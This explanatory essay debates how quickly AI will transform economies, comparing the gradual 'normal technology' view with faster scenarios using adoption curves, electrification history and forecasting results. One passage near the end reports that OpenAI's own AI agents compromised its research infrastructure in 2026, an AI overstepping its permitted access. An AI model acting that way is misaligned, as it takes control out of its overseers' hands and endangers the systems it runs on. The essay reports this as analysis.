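# How fast AI will change society, and whether real-world testing slows it down

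## From a new AI model to a changed economy

Forecasts of how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change economies and daily life range from a few years to several decades, though forecasters mostly agree that AI systems are improving fast. AI has apparently resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that mentions the Navier–Stokes result in a footnote, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on national productivity growth to be small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) likewise calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large".

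Producing a mathematical proof with AI takes a capable model and someone to check the result. But output per worker rises only if many people change how they work, and several things have to happen first.

### From the laboratory to the law firm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from a new AI model to a changed economy into stages. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, set by something outside the AI system. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell (2026), illustrates the stages with a single product, a legal research tool.

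The process begins with an *invention*, a new AI method or model that can do something earlier ones could not. In this example, the invention is a language model that reads and summarises court judgments better than earlier models. A software company connects the model to a database of cases, adds links to the sources and sells the result to lawyers. That product is an *application* of the model (Narayanan and Kapoor call this stage innovation). *Deployment* happens when the company switches the tool on for its subscribers, even if nobody opens it.

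*Adoption* is the decision to use the tool. Lawyers and their firms can make this decision separately. In a survey by 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, nearly 70% of legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools for work and 42% used tools made for law, but only 34% reported adoption across their firm.

*Diffusion* is wider and slower. More firms use AI, each firm uses it for more of its work, and organisations, laws and habits change to fit it. If research that took an hour now takes a minute, a law firm that bills by the hour has to find another way to charge. Junior lawyers who would once have learned their trade by reading hundreds of documents have to learn it some other way.

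Lawyers in late 2026 use AI widely but have only begun to reorganise their work around it. Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026) reports that 80.5% of legal professionals use AI, but 57.9% of respondents saw no effect on hiring, and the billable hour was still the most common way to charge. There are also signs of deeper change. Among corporate legal departments that use outside law firms, 54% told Everlaw, which runs a litigation platform, that AI had already reduced the work they send out. According to CNBC's *AI is changing how lawyers work*, the firm A&O Shearman is creating careers in legal engineering that barely existed a few years ago. The companies behind these surveys sell technology to lawyers, so their adoption figures may run high. Their commercial interest is a less likely explanation for the gap between using AI and reorganising around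 it, since a vendor would gain more by reporting that the reorganisation had already happened.

The later stages also affect the earlier ones. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes a feedback loop between adoption and innovation. He says AI has learned what it could from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. If that is right, slow adoption delays the development of better products as well as their effects. Whether it is right depends on what real-world use contributes to AI's progress.

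### Two jobs for real-world testing

Running an AI system on real tasks serves two purposes that people often discuss as one. It lets developers find and fix the system's failures, which is *learning from use*. It also produces *safety evidence*, meaning results that show whether the system fails rarely enough for anyone to rely on it.

In an early test of AI legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries, put them to three commercial tools and the general model GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They defined hallucinations as answers that contain incorrect information or falsely claim that a source supports a point. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the queries accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Those scores are for the 2024 products and are no guide to current ones. But each wrong answer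 gave a vendor something to fix, and the results gave law firms an error rate they could consider before trusting a tool with a client's case.

Suppose a much more capable model arrives and handles legal research well from its first day. The vendor has little left to fix, so learning from use shrinks almost to nothing. But a law firm still has to check that the tool is reliable. In 200 test queries, a tool that invents a precedent in one answer out of a thousand would probably show no errors, just like a tool that never invents one. To tell them apart, the firm needs thousands of checked answers, however capable the model is. A more capable system may therefore need less learning from use but just as much safety evidence. Much of the argument about how fast AI can spread depends on which of these two needs is slowing it down in a given line of work.

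### The adoption curve

Once a technology is good enough and trusted enough to spread, the share of potential users who have adopted it tends to trace an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn seed among farmers in the American Midwest, and the same logistic formula is still the starting point:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

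Here t is the year, t0 is the year in which half the potential users have adopted, and r sets the speed of adoption. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, multiplies the whole expression by a ceiling on adoption, since some people may never adopt.

Economists have rival explanations for the S-shaped curve of technology adoption. One is that adoption spreads like an epidemic, as people learn about a technology from those who already use it. The share of people using it then grows each year by roughly r × share × (1 − share), where r sets the speed of spread. Growth is slow when there are few users to learn from or few people left to persuade. Another explanation is that firms differ, so large or skilled ones find the technology worthwhile early and the others adopt it later.

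Under the formula, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters is e^(r(t − t0)). This ratio is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 29 years if r is 0.15 a year and 7 years if r is 0.6. A technology at 10% adoption in 2026 would reach 90% in 2055 on the slow curve and in 2033 on the fast one.

The formula measures how many people use a technology but not how much they use it, which is a serious weakness for studying economic effects. A lawyer who asks an AI tool one question a week counts the same as one who drafts every contract with it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following the logistic pattern once the data include intensity of use. The number of AI users could therefore follow a steep S-curve while the amount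 of work done with AI grows much more slowly.

### Electricity in the factory

Economists looking for a precedent usually start with electricity, the textbook case of a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that people use across the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to meet all three conditions. The label is loose, and David and Wright (2003) complained in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that economists had applied it to so many technologies, from waterwheels to lasers, that history might not have had that many revolutions. But nobody disputes that it fits electricity, whose record is unusually well documented.

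*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room of machines could stop.

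Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electricity. Factory owners mostly used motors to replace the steam engine and left the shafts and belts in place. In some textile mills, large motors turned the old shafts for more than a thousand looms. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor.

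By then, without heavy shafting overhead, a factory could have one storey and lighter walls, and managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them. Electricians could rewire one department while the others kept working. These changes in layout were worth more than the savings in fuel.

Electricity took decades to spread through American homes and factories. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric light had reached 3% of homes, and electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both took roughly two more decades to reach half. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright. In the logistic formula, these shares give a growth rate r of about 0.15 a year before 1919 and slightly less afterwards,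 which is close to the curve that takes 29 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Much of the delay was financial. A steam-powered plant that still worked was too valuable to scrap, so owners added motors to the equipment they had. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, and a strong investment market in the 1920s then let firms build new plants around unit drive.

The productivity gain came later still. David remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos, the generators of the day, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. In Devine's series for capital alone, output per unit of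 capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years.

The productivity surge of the 1920s came from electrification and a changed labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then closed it off by law. David and Wright find that hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, and both practices helped in the new factories. Because electrification was only part of the cause, it is risky to infer a standard delay between a new technology and its economic effects from the history of the electric motor. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification a good comparison for AI but gives equal weight to two other episodes: the great boom after the Second World War, which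 no radical new technology drove, and the productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early.

### How long other technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, in fields such as transport, telecommunications, steel and health care. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported a mean of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, and most of the variation was between technologies rather than between countries.

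Newer technologies arrived faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, including long before digital networks. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

The 45-year and 15-year adoption lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, averaged over rich and poor countries, and neither is a forecast for AI. They leave out how long the technology then takes to spread along the S-curve and how intensively it is used. Gaps in intensity have persisted, and by the same paper's estimate, developing economies still use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. The shrinking lags are good evidence that new tools now reach people sooner, but much weaker evidence that firms reorganise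 sooner.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts economic statistics. General-purpose technologies require new processes, products, business models and skills, and national accounts measure spending on these poorly, even when it creates something of lasting value. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the consequences.

If a law firm with 100 lawyers takes five of them off client work for a year to rebuild its research and drafting around AI, it pays for the same hours but bills about 5% less. Its measured productivity falls by about 5%, even though it has produced something valuable, a better way of working. A few years later, the firm handles more cases with the same staff. The entire gain is then counted as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on that earlier year of effort. Across an economy, measured productivity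 growth is too low at first and too high later, and the dip followed by a climb looks like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017, once they counted unmeasured investment tied to computer hardware and software. A 2018 version of their paper gave the same figure for 2017 and 11.3% for the end of 2004, so the gap was still widening decades after computers entered offices. They found that the corresponding effect for AI was small but growing at the time.

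Furman sees firms at several points on the curve. He told Feng Difan (2026) of the Chinese news outlet Yicai that some are putting many hours into working out how to use AI without producing more, most have not yet applied it on any scale, and perhaps one in ten has worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the United States was already moving into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the growth he cited, and noted that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

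The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A dip could mean that a technology is about to raise productivity or that firms are wasting their time on it. The 2026 figures are therefore consistent with three different expectations. On the gradual view, AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and institutions set the pace of every stage after invention. On the rapid view, the transformation will take a few years, because capable AI will need little real-world practice or will spread through its boldest users. On the intermediate view, change will be fast by historical standards but slowed by bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the others become.

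## The case that change will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the gradual view most fully in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term allows for enormous effects. They use it to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future. They give change over decades as the median outcome but don't attach probabilities, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

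They have since restated the view twice. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered common misreadings. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They kept the same core argument, while calling advanced AI transformative and saying they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

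### The argument in five steps

1. AI's benefits and harms come from deployment, when people can put a system to work, and not from its development in a laboratory.
2. Several stages lie between a new model and a changed economy, and each has its own speed limit.
3. The later stages feed lessons back to the earlier ones, so slow adoption also delays better products.
4. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, in people's habits, the organisation of firms, the law and the time that real-world trials take.
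5. An AI system cannot remove an outside limit by improving its own design, so better AI does not make these limits go away.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will arrive slowly even if its capabilities advance fast.

The argument depends heavily on the third step, because it means each round of improvement has to wait for a round of use. Otherwise, a very good model might shrink the application stage to almost nothing, and only adoption and diffusion would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could expand on the last.

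The five steps explain where delay comes from, but not how long it lasts. Someone could accept all five and still expect the whole process to take six years. Narayanan and Kapoor infer their forecast of decades from a few precedents. With electricity, computers and the internet, the back-and-forth between new products and wider use went on for several decades, and they expect the same of AI.

### What slows each stage

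Narayanan's World Bank slides give an example, a way to measure progress and a set of limits for each stage. In this report's terms, these are roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | The "last mile" from model to product; unreliable performance |
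| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The argument depends least on the limit on invention, because Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their conclusion would hold even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit. They note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that ideas turn over as quickly. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers themselves sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. But given how fast models have improved since the essay came out, researchers' tendency to crowd around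 established ideas looks like a weak limit on progress.

Applications are harder to build than test scores suggest. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but this revealed little about whether it could practise law. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade, but automating it would barely change the profession. Automating court filings would change it much more, but reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like, so no benchmark measures this work well. Another obstacle is what Narayanan and Kapoor call the *capability–reliability gap*, the difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably. If a firm used an AI agent that books the right flight nine times in ten to arrange travel for a thousand employees, it would have to correct about a hundred bookings.

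Adoption takes time because users have to learn what a tool is good for and where it goes wrong. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI developer cannot collect it from documents, and what the developer learns at one company may not apply at the next. Companies and hospitals may refuse to share data, or the law may forbid it. So even where thousands of organisations use AI at once, lessons learned at one may spread slowly to the others.

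The limits on diffusion are the least predictable, because removing them often takes collective action. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were no longer bottlenecks because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, they expect competition to cancel some of the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, neither side is better off and the judge has more to read. This last point concerns how much AI will be worth rather than how soon its effects will arrive.

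### Why a breakthrough should not change the forecast

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and the model disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They wrote that they had predicted gradual effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall." Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should therefore change whether people accept their argument.

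They also read GPT-5 differently from its critics. They thought ChatGPT's new ability to choose automatically between faster and slower models mattered more to ordinary users than a leap in capability would have. OpenAI was also sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they worked directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. OpenAI would have little reason to do this if it expected raw capability alone to overcome every obstacle.

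*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, even if one system suddenly becomes able to do a very wide range of tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has many definitions, one of which is a system that can do all economically valuable work.) Their original essay also gave an economic reason. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its market value and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Because the list of valuable tasks keeps changing, there is no single day when a large part of the economy becomes automated.

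The hardest case for those who expect change to take decades is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the guide, they reply that bottlenecks outside AI research would remain. Even if such a system could find a promising drug in a week, doctors would still need years of clinical trials to learn whether the drug was safe and effective, because regulators demand the evidence and patients' bodies take time to respond.

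But they also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This concession is in tension with the rest of their argument. If better design cannot overcome the outside limits, self-improvement should not change the forecast. If it does change the forecast, then capability matters, at least at the extreme. The sensible reading is that an ordinary new model is almost no evidence about the pace of social change, while a system that could redesign itself without human help would be some evidence.

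In 2025 they wrote that they seldom discussed recursive self-improvement and that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In late 2026 how to measure progress towards it was the first question on the new lab's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks where software can check the answer, on which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which is wise because such results can go out of date in months.

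### A forecast that is also advice

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and the two are hard to separate in their argument. They write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to it. They also write that societies probably will not, and should not, let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people to improve AI.

The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years, asked them what the world would look like in 2027. They replied that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think political and institutional choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Their forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on people continuing to test products, enforce safety rules and hold companies responsible for accidents.

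Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and another for how seriously they take the bottlenecks. One corner holds people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the "missing quadrant" of the title, which takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they do not recommend delay for its own sake.

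Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other might reply only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps through computer simulation or a redesigned regulatory process. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan likewise advises governments to promote diffusion rather than innovation.

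If a government took this advice, AI's effects would arrive sooner. "Decades" is therefore a forecast for institutions that do not reform much, and it could turn out too long if they reform well. The four theses in the 2026 restatement fit this reading. According to them, human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI capabilities do, and they include no number of years.

### Could anything prove it wrong?

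Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis can look unfalsifiable because it is compatible with breakthroughs and disappointments, and with both modest and enormous effects. They have encouraged this suspicion by saying that the thesis is the causal account of how AI affects society rather than a claim about any particular effect, that many readers find it almost tautological, and that it is a very weak claim.

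Some of the criticism is about the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems, which few people would call normal. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. They add that, in an ideal world, they would have called the essay "AI as Technology".

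One of their two replies on testability is that they are stating a worldview, which can seem obvious to its holders and still be worth stating when other people find a rival worldview just as obvious. This justifies writing the essay but does not make it testable.

Their other reply is better because it involves measurement. They are expanding their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into a warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. After that point, any delay must come from people and institutions. If agents could do most of an accountant's work and accounting firms still took fifteen years to reorganise, that would show the barriers were real, whereas reorganising in two years would be strong evidence against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely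 wrong than slightly wrong. In April 2025 they also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks, even where regulation didn't prevent it, and that the adoption rate was a key thing to watch.

The objection that this view can't be tested therefore applies to its framework but not to its forecast. Almost no evidence could show that AI affects society without anyone using it. But if several heavily regulated industries reorganised around AI before 2030, that would be strong evidence against the forecast that change will take decades. Such evidence could appear within a few years, whereas confirming the forecast would take a generation.

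### One prediction and its record

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that forecasting tournaments can already test. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They had teams of people especially in mind, above all teams with simple automated tools. (They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

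Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled human teams are already close to the limit of accuracy in geopolitical forecasting, because much of the remaining uncertainty is *irreducible error*, which no forecaster can remove. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For a fair coin, the best possible forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25 every time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that average. They think many geopolitical events are similarly unpredictable. In chess, by contrast, a machine can beat any human by calculating faster.

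Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that human evolution did not select for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think humans have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limit they meant depends on the available data, not on biology. Better polls, for example, make elections easier to forecast. They said trained people with suitable tools can get close to that limit.

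When they published the prediction, AI was well behind human forecasters, but it no longer is. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs a benchmark, FutureEval, that compares AI systems with people, including its own professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best bots has scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots were behind.

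| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 gap of 0.26 points per question is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

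In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, AI did better still. On 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September, and that no AI had won it before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. But he thinks AI is now close to the best humans, which is the opposite of what he argued a year earlier.

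Narayanan and Kapoor said AI would not forecast meaningfully better than skilled humans, and in the closest thing to a direct test, between teams, it has not done better at all. These results do contradict the stronger claim that AI could not match skilled forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not make that claim. The Cup is weak evidence against them, because the two bots finished ahead of an open field, not a trained team. Neither result isolates geopolitics. FutureEval's questions also cover science, technology, health and AI itself.

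The prediction stands for now, but it looks much less safe than it did in 2025. If human teams really are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop, producing a tie. But there would also be a tie at some point if AI were on its way to overtaking them. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then about one point by the summer, a change too small to mean much. In February, Metaculus cited projections that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. A clear lead for the bots on geopolitical questions over several seasons would refute the prediction.

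Some people think that moment has already come. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and he believes the story. But traders profit by beating the market price, often through speed, and that doesn't show they can beat the considered forecast of a trained team. The story may also be unrepresentative, because founders whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences.

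How much forecasts can improve on those of the best humans may also depend on the question. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from the same blog, suggests that for a question such as whether the United States will bomb a given country this year, prediction markets add little compared with knowing whether the country is Iran or Canada. Forecasts may have more room to improve on a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, where a much deeper understanding of AI could help.

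The prediction is also unclear about which AI tools the humans may use, which could unfairly protect it from being proved wrong. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI for research, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to improve both human and AI forecasts. If "trained humans" may consult the same models they compete against, AI can outperform them only when human judgement makes the forecast worse. A fair test would fix in advance which tools the people can use. The original wording, "simple automated tools", seems to exclude a frontier model that does a week's research in half an hour.

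If bots clearly beat people at forecasting, that would do little to weaken the case that change will take decades, because none of its five steps depends on people being good at forecasting. The prediction about forecasting skill supports a separate claim, that people working with AI can stay roughly as capable as AI working alone and so keep control of it.

### Other reasons to expect slow change

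The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, also treats diffusion as central. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gets ahead in a technological revolution by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, a process that takes decades. A common alternative view is that countries get ahead by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead as machine-based manufacturing spread across many of its industries. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in important parts of the electronics industry, but the United States made wider use of computers.

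Ding sees skill as the main bottleneck. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to thousands of uses, and training them takes years. This reason for delay may be more fragile than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor give. If AI systems could do the adapting themselves, a shortage of engineers would matter much less, but a hospital would still want evidence that a diagnostic tool was safe. Ding's central claim, however, does not depend on slow diffusion. Even if AI spread through leading economies in five years, the country that spread it most widely could still gain the most.

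People who want to protect existing professions and institutions may also expect slow change, because they intend to cause it. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They think such resistance can provide useful time but hinders progress once preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. It could delay AI's effects even where the technology is ready and the safety evidence is good. It could also collapse quickly if voters or competitors decided that the delay was harming them too much.

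## The case that change will come within years

The fullest answer to the view that change will be gradual is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and then to become capable enough to invalidate most estimates of what it cannot do. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, had covered much of the same ground in *Asterisk* magazine in April of that year. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that change would come faster.

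Besides expecting AI to improve itself, they think bold users will take up AI long before cautious ones. The AI Futures Project adds that adopting AI requires less reorganisation than adopting earlier technologies did. Both points could hold even if people go on doing most AI research.

### Bold users and cautious ones

As part of their evidence for slow adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

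The AI Futures Project replies that these examples cover only the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor holds meetings, pays a developer, hires specialists to connect the tool to its records and trains its doctors, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan opens ChatGPT. One of the group's members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that growing numbers of colleagues were already doing this regularly in 2025, mostly without involving their institutions.

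Developers sometimes take even greater risks. In July 2025 the social network X released what the AI Futures Project describes as an untested update to its built-in chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This makes it hard to believe that fear of small errors will hold AI back for decades.

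The Grok incident is good evidence about how readily companies deploy AI, but weaker evidence about how readily people rely on it when a mistake would hurt them. Narayanan told Cotra that the damage errors do explains much of where AI agents work well and where they don't. A research tool that writes a flawed report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. A wrong answer from Grok does most of its users very little harm, and a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems still decides on the treatment. People risk little by relying on AI in such cases, but they also risk little when the harm would fall on somebody else, which is more worrying.

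A better example, if true, comes from April 2025, when several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set tariff rates for different countries. Their evidence was that the rates matched a method four popular chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied using AI to set the rates. The AI Futures Project uses the story to argue that hours of use are a poor measure of influence. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that AI took up only a few per cent of working time, but an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session.

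A bold minority can change a whole economy only if it is large or others copy it. If firms that produce a tenth of a country's output doubled their production and other firms changed nothing, total output would rise by 10%. Furman guesses that perhaps one firm in ten has already gained a lot from AI, which would fit the tenth in this example, but nothing suggests that those firms have doubled their output.

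Competition could also push companies to adopt AI quickly. Cotra described a future in which chief executives have to let AI make their strategic decisions because every rival does, and are in charge only on paper. Narayanan agreed that companies were "definitely headed for that world", but expected it to take decades. He also doubted that AI could make companies successful in general, since success means having an edge over competitors, and they could all use the same system. But a company might still have to adopt AI to keep up. That pressure could spread AI through software or advertising within a few years, but courts have no competitors, and hospitals rarely lose patients to others that adopt AI faster.

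### The last job and the first large consequence

Cotra thinks that she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. He was asking when AI would have replaced people in every job, which depends on the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. She was asking when AI would first have an explosive consequence somewhere, and that needs only one field, or one user, to move fast.

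Suppose five industries would take 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 years to hand most of their work to AI. The first large consequence could arrive in year 2 and the last job could go in year 40, while someone watching the middle industry would report a ten-year transition. These dates mark different points in the same process, so evidence that courts are slow to adopt AI is highly relevant to Narayanan's date but almost irrelevant to Cotra's.

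She was thinking especially of harmful uses, because criminals do not wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan replied that he thought cybersecurity was in fairly good shape, since defenders can automate their work as well as attackers can. Pandemics worried him more, but he said governments were badly prepared for them even without AI.

Narayanan's view of cybersecurity looks less convincing after what happened in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The trouble started with the people who use AI most aggressively, as one would expect from Cotra's argument. But the consequences were far from explosive, and OpenAI responded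 by tightening its controls. Narayanan had expected this kind of sequence, in which smaller failures give warning of larger ones.

### AI as a new colleague

Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after rebuilding their factories. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will be much easier to absorb, because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal, and a politician as they would a member of staff. Organisations routinely take in new people by explaining the job in ordinary language, checking the first few pieces of work and then handing over more. They can introduce a language model in a similar way, whereas the prediction tools of the 2010s needed specialists to install them and training before anyone could use them.

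The group admitted in 2025 that AI was not yet a full replacement for a paralegal or a junior aide. Cotra thought this was because AI, though already superhuman at some tasks such as coding, was still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. She argued that once those two abilities reach human level, developers may not need to collect huge amounts of data to make AI reliable in each new job. Narayanan accepted that this was possible. He thought closing the gap between capability and reliability would probably take a long time, but did not have to.

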